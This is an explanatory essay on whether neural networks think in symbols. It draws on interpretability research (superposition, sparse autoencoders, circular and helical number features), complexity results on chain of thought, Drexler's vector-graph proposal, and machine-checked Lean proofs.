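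Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of feature strengths f into fewer numbers x and then rebuild it:

- x = Wf
- f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One network had two dimensions for representing five features. When the features were often active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When they were rarer, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

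Opposites are a cheap arrangement because an active feature gives its partner a negative reading, which ReLU removes. Positive overlaps do the harm, as *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains, and a pentagon has some. Its neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31. If we number the features in order around the pentagon, the readings before the offset are:

| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
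|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU removes the interference from the first row, leaving only feature 1. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls this suppression of small interference essential. In the second row, however, the same step removes features 1 and 3 and leaves feature 2, which was not in the input, whereas writing the symbols P and R never adds a Q.

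### No fixed alphabet

In a toy network the researchers choose the features, so they know how many there are. Nobody has such a list for a language model. The usual way to look for one is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry, or latent, and most strengths come out as zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimizes

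squared error of the rebuilt vector + λ × a penalty for active latents

and researchers then work out what each latent stands for from the texts that activate it. They have to choose the size of the dictionary in advance.

If a model had a fixed alphabet, increasingly large dictionaries should converge on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. As the dictionaries grew, the error fell by more than half and was still falling at the largest size, although the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44.

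To test for completeness, researchers added latents from the 1,536-entry dictionary to the 768-entry one. A latent that improved the rebuilt vectors carried information the small dictionary lacked, while one that made them worse duplicated something already there. Of the added latents, 657 pointed in a new direction (a cosine below 0.7 with every existing entry), including one for the phrase "make sure". These usually improved the rebuilt vectors.

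The latents in the larger dictionaries can also be split into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, to rebuild each from about four of 2,304 simpler directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the simpler directions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. However, the simpler directions account for only 55% of the variance in the original ones.

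The penalty for active latents helps explain why larger dictionaries contain such mixtures. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one, so it scores better on sparsity even if the network has exactly six features. Unstable dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that the network has no canonical units. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such units exist, and they examined only GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. But their result does show that we can't treat the latents in an arbitrary trained dictionary as a model's canonical units.

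### Circles and curves

Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. They also reported that the circles represent time continuously, with early hours shifting a day's vector towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. On this reading, a point between Monday and Tuesday would represent a time such as late Monday.

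Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points in between mean anything. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average vectors for the seven days and pushed activations along it in equal steps, early in Llama 3.1 8B. Near each weekday the later layers hardly responded, and between weekdays they responded sharply. The researchers then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

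- **Time of day.** Clock times moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.
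- **Uncertainty.** With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved towards the centre of the circle, not around it.
- **Ordinary web text.** Weekday vectors were widely scattered, but mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven together. After a correction for this shift they formed seven separate clusters.

The weekdays come close to being characters, because the gaps between them are unused. The evidence has some weaknesses, however. Much of the step-like response comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and researchers do not yet know how reliably a weak response identifies a real state. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that output probabilities changed smoothly as they moved activations from Wednesday to Thursday. Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes when they intervened near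 the end of the network, where a change passes almost directly into the output. Their early interventions are the better test, because the later layers can still treat the vector as one day or another.

A quantity is a harder case for the symbolic view than weekdays, which are already discrete. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives tokens rather than characters. The researchers averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

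The vectors for the 150 character counts lie along a curve, which is a compromise between a straight line and a separate perpendicular direction for each count. A straight line would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart, while 150 perpendicular directions would use more dimensions than necessary. The curve causes interference, because each count's vector resembles those of its neighbours, points partly away from those further off, and points partly towards those further off still. Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the position on the curve.

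The curve affects what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke a 42-character line by replacing the count information at the end of the line with the average for another count. Attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other at a particular offset, and several heads with different offsets together estimate the remaining space. But probes trained to read the count were typically off by about five characters. If 42 and 43 were separate characters in Goodman's sense, it should be possible to read the count more accurately.

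Curves are another possible explanation for the unstable dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the autoencoders split curved structures, such as those for years and temperatures, into many partly redundant pieces. Many different sets of pieces can cover the same curve equally well, so two dictionaries may differ even though both describe it correctly. Someone who examines the pieces one at a time can easily miss the curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, found that automatic labels for features often did not describe the features' role in counting.

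### Adding without carrying

Addition has a familiar symbolic procedure, in which we add the digits column by column and carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a different one in three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number a by a position on a line and on four circles, which the number goes round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The combined shape is a generalized helix. On a circle with period T, the number has the angle 360° × a/T, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59 this gives:

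| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

No step carries a 1. The largest circle alone would be enough to get 95, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would produce 94 or 96. The extra circles protect the sum against such errors, because on the smallest circle 94 and 96 are both 180° away from 95.

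To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and inserted a fitted helix vector for the right one. This raised the model's score for the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the real activation. However, they could not isolate the operation that adds the two angles, and the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

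*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than turning its circle of months by six places. Engels and colleagues had reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use their circles for such problems. When Feucht and colleagues copied Llama 3.1 8B's internal result for "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the answer tended to become February. Copying in the other direction made the model answer an ordinary sum with 14. The circle of months is present where the question names the month, but not at the position and layer where the addition takes place.

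At that layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP, do most of the computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours alike. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching those two off moved some of the probability to neighbouring answers, as the angles in the table would suggest. The model is less reliable at converting the sum back to a month. When it got month questions wrong, it had still computed the correct sum in 63% of the tests.

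Claude 3.5 Haiku also splits addition into parts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths for 36 + 59, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. If the first puts the sum in the nineties and the second gives a 5, the sum must be 95. The longer companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, identifies a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5.

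When Claude was asked how it had added two numbers to get 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without them. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add, but Claude's answer is evidence that the procedure a model writes out in symbols can differ from the one it uses internally.

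### Symbols in unfamiliar coordinates

A defender of symbols can reply that some of these cases are symbolic structures described in unfamiliar coordinates. Tensor products already show that a vector can hold distinct parts without any visible boundary between them. The comparison so far is mixed:

| | Symbols in a formalism | Learned representations |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | Gaps separate the characters | Weekdays are nearly discrete, character counts are graded |
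| Reuse | One rule applies to any content | One group of neurons adds numbers, months, weekdays and hours |
| Context dependence | A mark keeps its identity beside other marks | Other active features and earlier words shift the vector |
| Tolerance of noise | A reader can restore a misshapen mark | Redundant circles help, but interference grows with the number of active features |
| Ease of checking | Anyone who knows the rules can check each line | Researchers have to intervene in the network |

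The reply is strongest for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are a generalized helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. Remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100 could also serve as a notation for numbers, and computer engineers use similar notations because they limit carrying. Llama's shared neurons apply the same procedure whether 8 stands for a number or for August, much as modus ponens applies to any P and Q. Even Claude's feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in the addition table that children memorize.

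If Gupta and colleagues are right, representations of weekdays also fit the symbolic account. Seven separate states arranged in a circle are an alphabet of seven characters, and their arrangement needs no more explanation than that of the numerals on a clock face.

The reply only partly succeeds for superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition may in effect simulate a much larger one with the same features and no interference. If the larger network's features were simply on or off, the smaller one would be an approximate symbol system. However, only the smaller network would mistakenly detect feature 2 when the input contained features 1 and 3, so a purely symbolic description would fail to predict some of its mistakes. The unstable dictionaries do not settle the matter, since a network with a definite alphabet could also produce them.

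Character counting is the clearest exception. The model represents the count as a position along a curve, and its line breaks depend on roughly where an activation falls on that curve. Activations for neighbouring counts also overlap, so new coordinates could not turn the curve into 150 separate symbols, though they could straighten it or give each position a simpler label.

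## What a neural network gains by writing things down

The networks described so far add numbers, count characters and tell subjects from objects entirely in vectors. Yet reasoning models do better on many tasks when they write out a chain of thought. People write while they think because writing stops small errors from accumulating, allows more steps than they can manage in their heads, and stores results for later or for someone else. A good notation can even help them see the next step. Machines might gain each of these benefits too, but it is less clear that they need symbols to do so.

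### Copying without drift

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing based his definition of computation on what a clerk does when calculating on paper. He gave the clerk a finite set of symbols and a finite number of states of mind, because with infinitely many of either, some would differ so little that the clerk would confuse them. Longer strings of symbols do not get around the limit on symbols, because nobody can tell sixteen nines from fifteen at a glance. The clerk has to read such a string in several looks.

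The more often information is copied, the more it helps to encode it in a finite set of symbols. Suppose a device has to pass on a 0 or a 1, and every copy adds a random error with a typical size of 0.05. If each copy reproduces the last one, errors included, the errors add up like a random walk, with a typical size of 0.05 × √N after N copies. After 400 copies that is 1, the distance between the 0 and the 1. If the device instead rounds to the nearer of the two values at every copy, an error does harm only if it exceeds 0.5 in a single copy, ten times its typical size. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of this happening even once in 400 copies is about 3 in 10²¹.

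Tokens work like the rounded copies, because a token carries none of the small errors in the vector that produced it.

One objection is that computers already store activation vectors as bits, so a vector can stay unchanged in memory for years. Errors arise only when the network computes one vector from another, and they have little chance to accumulate in a single pass through an 80-layer model. Networks can also clean up their vectors without writing anything. ReLU removes slight interference, and Llama 3.1 8B appears to have the gaps between its weekday vectors that error correction requires.

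Rounding also discards information about the model's confidence. A model that gave its chosen token a probability of 51% writes the same mark as one that gave it 99%, and if the mark is wrong, the mistake passes unchanged to later steps. Discrete marks prevent drift but not errors of reasoning. Turing's argument is therefore weak for a single pass through a network and much stronger for a computation of thousands of successive steps.

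### More steps than layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a vector at layer 40 can influence later positions only from layer 41 upwards. A longer prompt therefore gives the model more to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Each token the model writes, however, is fed back in as input and passes through every layer, so in a chain of a thousand tokens, up to a thousand passes can build on one another.

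Shuffling five cards shows why this matters. Let R mean "move the last card to the front" and S mean "swap the first two cards". Starting from A B C D E, the sequence R, S, R, S gives:

| Shuffle | Order of the cards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| R | E A B C D |
| S | A E B C D |
| R | D A E B C |
| S | A D E B C |

Anyone who writes down the order after each shuffle can handle a sequence of any length, because each line depends only on the line above and the next shuffle. A faster way is to combine shuffles first. For example, R followed by S is the same as one shuffle, "move the last card to second place", and doing that twice also turns A B C D E into A D E B C. Many people working at once could merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses this tree of merges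 to show that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of shuffles, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds.

The number of rounds, ten here, still grows with the length of the sequence, but some similar problems need only a constant number. For example, you can tell which side of a coin is up after a series of turns by counting the turns and checking whether the total is odd. Shuffles of up to four cards also reduce to a fixed number of counting steps, but nobody has found such a reduction for five.

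Complexity theory makes the difference precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines the two classes of problem that matter here:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates. A single gate may check whether enough of its inputs are on, however many inputs it has.
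- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing shuffles of five objects is complete for NC¹, meaning that a constant-depth circuit for this task would yield one for every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, in which case no such circuit exists.

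### What a chain of thought adds in theory

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of tokens it may write before answering. For an input of length n, they found:

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory proportional to log n |
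| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do, including shuffles of five objects |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state with each symbol it reads. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track their order through a series of shuffles.

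Merrill and Sabharwal obtained the positive results by showing how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the idealized version of Turing's clerk, by writing one token per step. Each token records what the machine did at that step, and the chain of tokens takes the place of the clerk's paper. To work out what is currently on the machine's tape, the model uses attention to look up earlier tokens, with a technique for matching stored numbers exactly.

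The proof assumes idealized attention, a slightly generalized normalization step, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

The second row of the table left open whether a very short chain helps. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that it does not, provided that a constant-depth circuit can check each step. With two possible tokens and an input of length 1,024, a chain of log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens can take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms. A circuit can test them all in parallel and accept if any of them is a valid chain that leads to acceptance. A chain of 1,024 tokens can take about 10³⁰⁸ forms, far too many to test this way.

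### Is the assumption still open?

The claim that a transformer cannot follow the shuffles without writing depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which still appears to be unproved. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that improving one constant in a known type of lower bound would prove that they differ, but nobody had published that improvement by August 2026.

AI systems have since settled many questions in this field, though apparently not this one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions TC⁰ and NC¹. In November Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

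The standard assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ could still be false. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, another standard assumption, on which researchers had based many results about how hard problems are. Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that those results may be true anyway. Similarly, even if TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, a transformer might still be unable to follow the shuffles, because transformers may be weaker than TC⁰ circuits. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) lists this weakness as a conjecture.

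The assumption is also unnecessary if numerical precision stays constant as the text grows and the model rounds the result of every operation. Transformers then fall within AC⁰, a class of constant-depth circuits that cannot take majority votes. Researchers proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot even tell whether a coin has been turned over an odd number of times in a long series of turns. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so this version is arguably closer to practice, but theorists often prefer growing precision because it lets a model track positions in long texts.

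### What happens when researchers erase the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on small transformers, mostly with four layers, that had to compose between 8 and 128 shuffles. The hardest version used the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote the running result after every shuffle solved sequences of every length. When the researchers replaced these written results with material that did not depend on their content, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned to write fewer steps than there were shuffles also failed to solve the task.

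The results also help explain why filler tokens cannot replace the chain. A thousand dots give the model more positions to compute at, but they don't carry the result of one pass into the next. He and colleagues prove that on tasks like this one, no transformer can do better than guessing on long inputs without its chain, however it was trained. For models with growing precision, their proof needs the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹.

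They then erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling its sentences did no harm. This suggests that by the end the models mostly read off a result already in the chain, since the order of the steps would matter if they were following an argument. However, nobody knows how well a constant-depth circuit could do on these problems. A model that learned to answer from its chain may also do worse without one than a model trained to answer directly.

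### Steps or symbols?

The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, but actual inputs are finite. If a model had 80 layers and needed four of them for each round of merging, it could complete 20 rounds, enough for about a million shuffles. A large model could therefore have enough layers for any sequence of shuffles likely to come up, without writing anything down. Training might not find such a solution, though. The small transformers of He and colleagues handled sequences without a chain only up to a certain length, which increased with the number of layers.

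A more fundamental objection is that although a transformer needs to feed its results back, the argument doesn't require those results to be words. In what researchers call latent reasoning, a model passes vectors from one step to the next, and this also gives it more steps than it has layers. The case for symbols is stronger when it combines serial computation with error control. Over thousands of steps, a model that feeds back vectors needs a way to stop small errors from growing, and rounding to tokens provides one. The gaps between weekdays suggest that a network could learn to restore its own vectors instead, but it would have to do so reliably for everything it carries forward.

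### Memory that outlasts the computation

Writing also preserves results after a computation ends. *Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) argues that intellectually competent machines must be able to write as well as read, because human knowledge accumulated through reading, reasoning and writing ideas down. Drexler complained that language models produced fluent text without building reliable knowledge. That complaint is out of date at least for mathematics, where a computer has checked Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP and anyone can build on it.

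A network's weights are a durable memory too, but adding a fact to them requires further training, and nobody can look up an entry in them. Saving activations instead takes far more space than saving text. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. To resume work without rereading a text, the model needs two stored vectors of 128 numbers per token for each of 8 heads in each of 80 layers. At 16 bits per number, this is about 328 kilobytes per token. A thousand-token passage takes up about 2 kilobytes as text and 328 megabytes as saved activations.

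Storage is cheap enough to save vectors, and many systems already do. Sharing them is harder. Each network learns its own directions for its features, so a vector from one model is usually meaningless in another, and even a new version of the same model may need its stored vectors recomputed. Later models and people can read a text that a model wrote in 2023. Text has this advantage because its readers share conventions, not just because it is discrete. A list of token numbers is also discrete, but it would be as unreadable as a vector to someone without the token table. If machines used a common vector format, the argument from shared memory would be much weaker.

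### Notation that suggests the next step

A notation can also help its user to have ideas. Kenneth Iverson, the Canadian inventor of the programming language APL, made this the subject of his 1979 Turing Award lecture. In the opening, which Jsoftware's *Notation as a Tool of Thought* reproduces, he quotes Charles Babbage on how algebraic signs assist reasoning by compressing much meaning into a small space. Iverson then complains that mathematical notation lacks universality, because its interpretation varies with the topic, the author and even the immediate context. Programming languages do better on this point, and a computer can execute them. Apart from universality and executability, he wanted a good notation to have five properties:

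- It easily expresses the constructs that arise in problems.
- It is suggestive, so that the form of an expression in one problem suggests related expressions for others.
- It subordinates detail, for example by giving a name to a long procedure.
- It is economical, expressing many ideas with a small vocabulary.
- It lends itself to formal proofs.

Suggestivity is the least obvious of these. In APL, a slash after an operation applies it across a list. Putting +/ before three copies of 5 gives 5 + 5 + 5, which is 5 times 3, and putting ×/ before them gives 5 × 5 × 5, which is 5 to the power of 3. The two expressions differ in only one sign, so a reader can easily see that a power is repeated multiplication, just as a product is repeated addition. The reader may then think to try other operations before the slash. For instance, the sign for "the larger of two numbers" gives the largest number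 in the list.

Iverson wrote for people, who can take in only a few symbols at a time and have to learn each new one. A transformer can attend to thousands of tokens at once, so economy of notation may matter less for it. What an expression suggests to a language model depends on its training texts, so the model may work better with a clumsy notation that appears in millions of documents than with an elegant one it has rarely seen. A model also doesn't have to calculate in the way its notation suggests. Claude, for example, reads and writes decimal digits, but it adds 36 and 59 internally without carrying the 1.

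Notation's ability to subordinate detail is the property most likely to carry over to neural networks. A model that represents many details at once risks interference between features. If it writes a definition and then uses only the name, it could leave the details in the text and retrieve them by attention when needed. This is an inference from how networks store features, and it is much weaker evidence than the theorems and experiments on serial computation.

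### How far models get without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) measured how much models can do without a chain of thought. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant questions. Special prompts and output restrictions prevented the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

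The researchers estimated the difficulty of each question in two ways. One is the average time a person needs, with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. The other is the smallest number of reasoning tokens with which o3-mini, an older reasoning model from OpenAI, got the answer right in eight attempts. For each model they fitted a curve to its success rate at increasing levels of difficulty and found the point where it succeeded half the time, known as its 50% horizon:

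| Measure of difficulty | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Doubling time (95% interval) | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solving time | about 3 minutes | 373 days (167–691) | about 7 minutes | about 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | about 1,500 | 437 days (341–571) | about 3,700 | about 12,000 |

So without writing anything down, GPT-5.5 has an even chance of answering a question that takes a person three minutes with pencil and paper. As for the second measure, a problem on which o3-mini needed at least 1,500 tokens does not necessarily require 1,500 sequential steps. A better model can apparently do much of that work in parallel or recall the result.

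One weakness of the study is that some questions test factual knowledge, so the horizon reflects memory as well as reasoning. The human times are also uncertain, because the researchers had no measured times for some benchmarks and relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. They dropped any question that o3-mini never solved, which could make the horizons look longer by removing some of the hardest cases. The horizons could also be too short, because reasoning models rarely have to answer at once and better prompts might improve their results. Ward and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound on unwritten reasoning.

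Models can do more and more without writing, but they still gain more when they write. Earlier research found that the horizon doubled every 182 days for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning. At that rate it grows about fourfold in a year, compared with twofold for models that may not write. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, and a software agent also runs programs and saves files. But Ward and colleagues report that the trends separated after GPT-4 and that most of the gains since then have come from reasoning in text.

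### Drexler's graphs of vectors

Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative to written text and raw activations called quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. In the abstract of his full 175-page report, *QNRs*, he criticizes natural language for its impoverished syntax and for a vocabulary that training cannot adjust smoothly. He would replace words with vectors and syntax with graphs, which are nodes joined by links.

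The sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" could become a graph with one node for the doctor, one for the lawyer and one for the act of helping. Links would mark who helped and who received the help. The vector at the doctor's node could record that she is clever and anything else the context reveals, including details of her appearance that are hard to put into words. If the next sentence were "She sent him no bill", its links would lead to the same two nodes, so no reader would have to work out whom "she" and "him" refer to. A tensor product representation packs the arrangement of the parts into a single vector, whereas a QNR keeps the arrangement outside the vectors, in links that a program can follow.

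A system built on this plan would work roughly as follows:

1. A network translates text into graphs. It learns to do so by translating text into a graph and back into text, and by filling in parts of graphs that the trainers have hidden.
2. The system stores the graphs in a large shared collection.
3. Given a question, it searches the collection for graphs with similar vectors. Drexler notes that the online marketplace Taobao already ran such searches over about a billion items.
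4. It combines what it finds. One graph might represent that someone with medical training helped the lawyer, and another that the doctor helped someone at noon. If the two are compatible, the system merges them into the more specific claim that the doctor helped the lawyer at noon.
5. It translates the result back into text where people need it.

The merging in step 4 is a looser version of unification, the matching procedure that logic programs use. Ordinary unification requires symbols to match exactly, while Drexler's version would accept vectors that are close enough.

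Drexler argues that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language, because vectors can stand for every word and more, and graphs can represent every grammatical structure and more. This is true, but a more expressive medium is not necessarily better to think in. Photographs, for example, would be a poor medium for algebra. Drexler says that a wider-ranging case is needed to show that QNRs would greatly outperform natural languages in practice.

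The proposal addresses most of the reasons for writing things down. A stored graph outlasts the computation, many systems can consult it, and results written in one step are available to the next. Its links are discrete, so they can be copied without drift, but its vectors can drift. Drexler suggests that a system could choose the vectors from a fixed list and store only each vector's number on the list. This would bring back Turing's finite set of symbols, with a much larger alphabet learned by a network. It would also discard the fine differences between vectors that make them more expressive than words, so a designer would have to decide how much precision to give up for stability.

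The entries in a fixed list can still change meaning. A reader of Drexler's later post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, objected in a comment that neither the post nor the prospectus mentions this drift. If developers retrain the network that reads the vectors, an old entry may come to mean something slightly different, and nobody would notice by looking at it. Words change meaning too, but people can consult dictionaries and older texts. A shared collection of vectors would need some equivalent, such as a reading network that never changes or ordinary text stored beside every graph.

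Drexler saw no sharp line between QNRs and existing combinations of vectors and graphs, and thought QNRs were arguably in use already. The closest systems in wide use today are more conservative than his plan. Many AI products store passages of text, each with a vector, so that a model can search for relevant passages by similarity. Microsoft's GraphRAG, released in 2024, also uses a language model to extract people, places and other entities from documents and link them in a graph. Both designs use vectors to help find entries, but still store the entries themselves in words.

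## Formal languages of proof and code as notation for machines

Writing a result in discrete tokens keeps it from drifting but doesn't correct it if it was wrong to begin with. Formal languages such as Python and Lean can catch many such mistakes, because their grammar and rules are exact enough for a computer to check or run. People designed both languages before language models could use them, and the most capable AI systems now rely on them heavily.

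Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, traces its logic to type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903. Type theory avoids the paradoxes that troubled mathematics at the time by turning them into errors of grammar. Since 2017, more than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that anyone can use in a new proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean over similar languages.

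### What Lean checks

The derivation of R from P → Q, Q → R and P looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop)
    (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) (h3 : P) : R :=
  h2 (h1 h3)
```

The first two lines are the statement. They introduce three propositions, name the assumptions h1, h2 and h3, and state the conclusion R. The last line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of P → Q as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So h1 applied to h3 is a proof of Q, and h2 applied to that is a proof of R. Lean would report an error for h1 (h2 h3), because h2 takes a proof of Q and h3 is a proof of P.

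A small program called the kernel does this checking. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it, so an AI system can guess freely and keep only the guesses that pass.

Machine checking matters most in long arguments. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If Claude had a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, and the errors were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1.5 in ten trillion. With a checker that rejects each failure, the same error rate would require only about 30 extra attempts. This comparison slightly understates the reliability of unchecked proofs, since readers can repair many small mistakes. But some repairs take a long time.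 Andrew Wiles, who first proved the theorem, needed a year to fix a gap that a reviewer found in 1993.

Checking also helps before a proof is complete. Anthropic reports that when Claude works on new problems, it appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses, much as it uses numerical simulations.

The dozens of Claude agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem needed more than Lean. In the first attempts, they lost track of what they had already done. They succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a graph of all the theorem statements and described each one in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it.

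### The proofs of 2026

Machine-written proofs have become very long:

| Project | Language | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, for comparison | Lean | 2.5 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean | 13 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | Lean | 17 million |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | Lean | 76,000 |
| Security properties of 123 software libraries | Rocq | about 180 million |

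The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Loeffler and Stoll had already added the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib as part of a project on the relevant number theory, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

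Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein ran the shorter proof through six kernels, and all six accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

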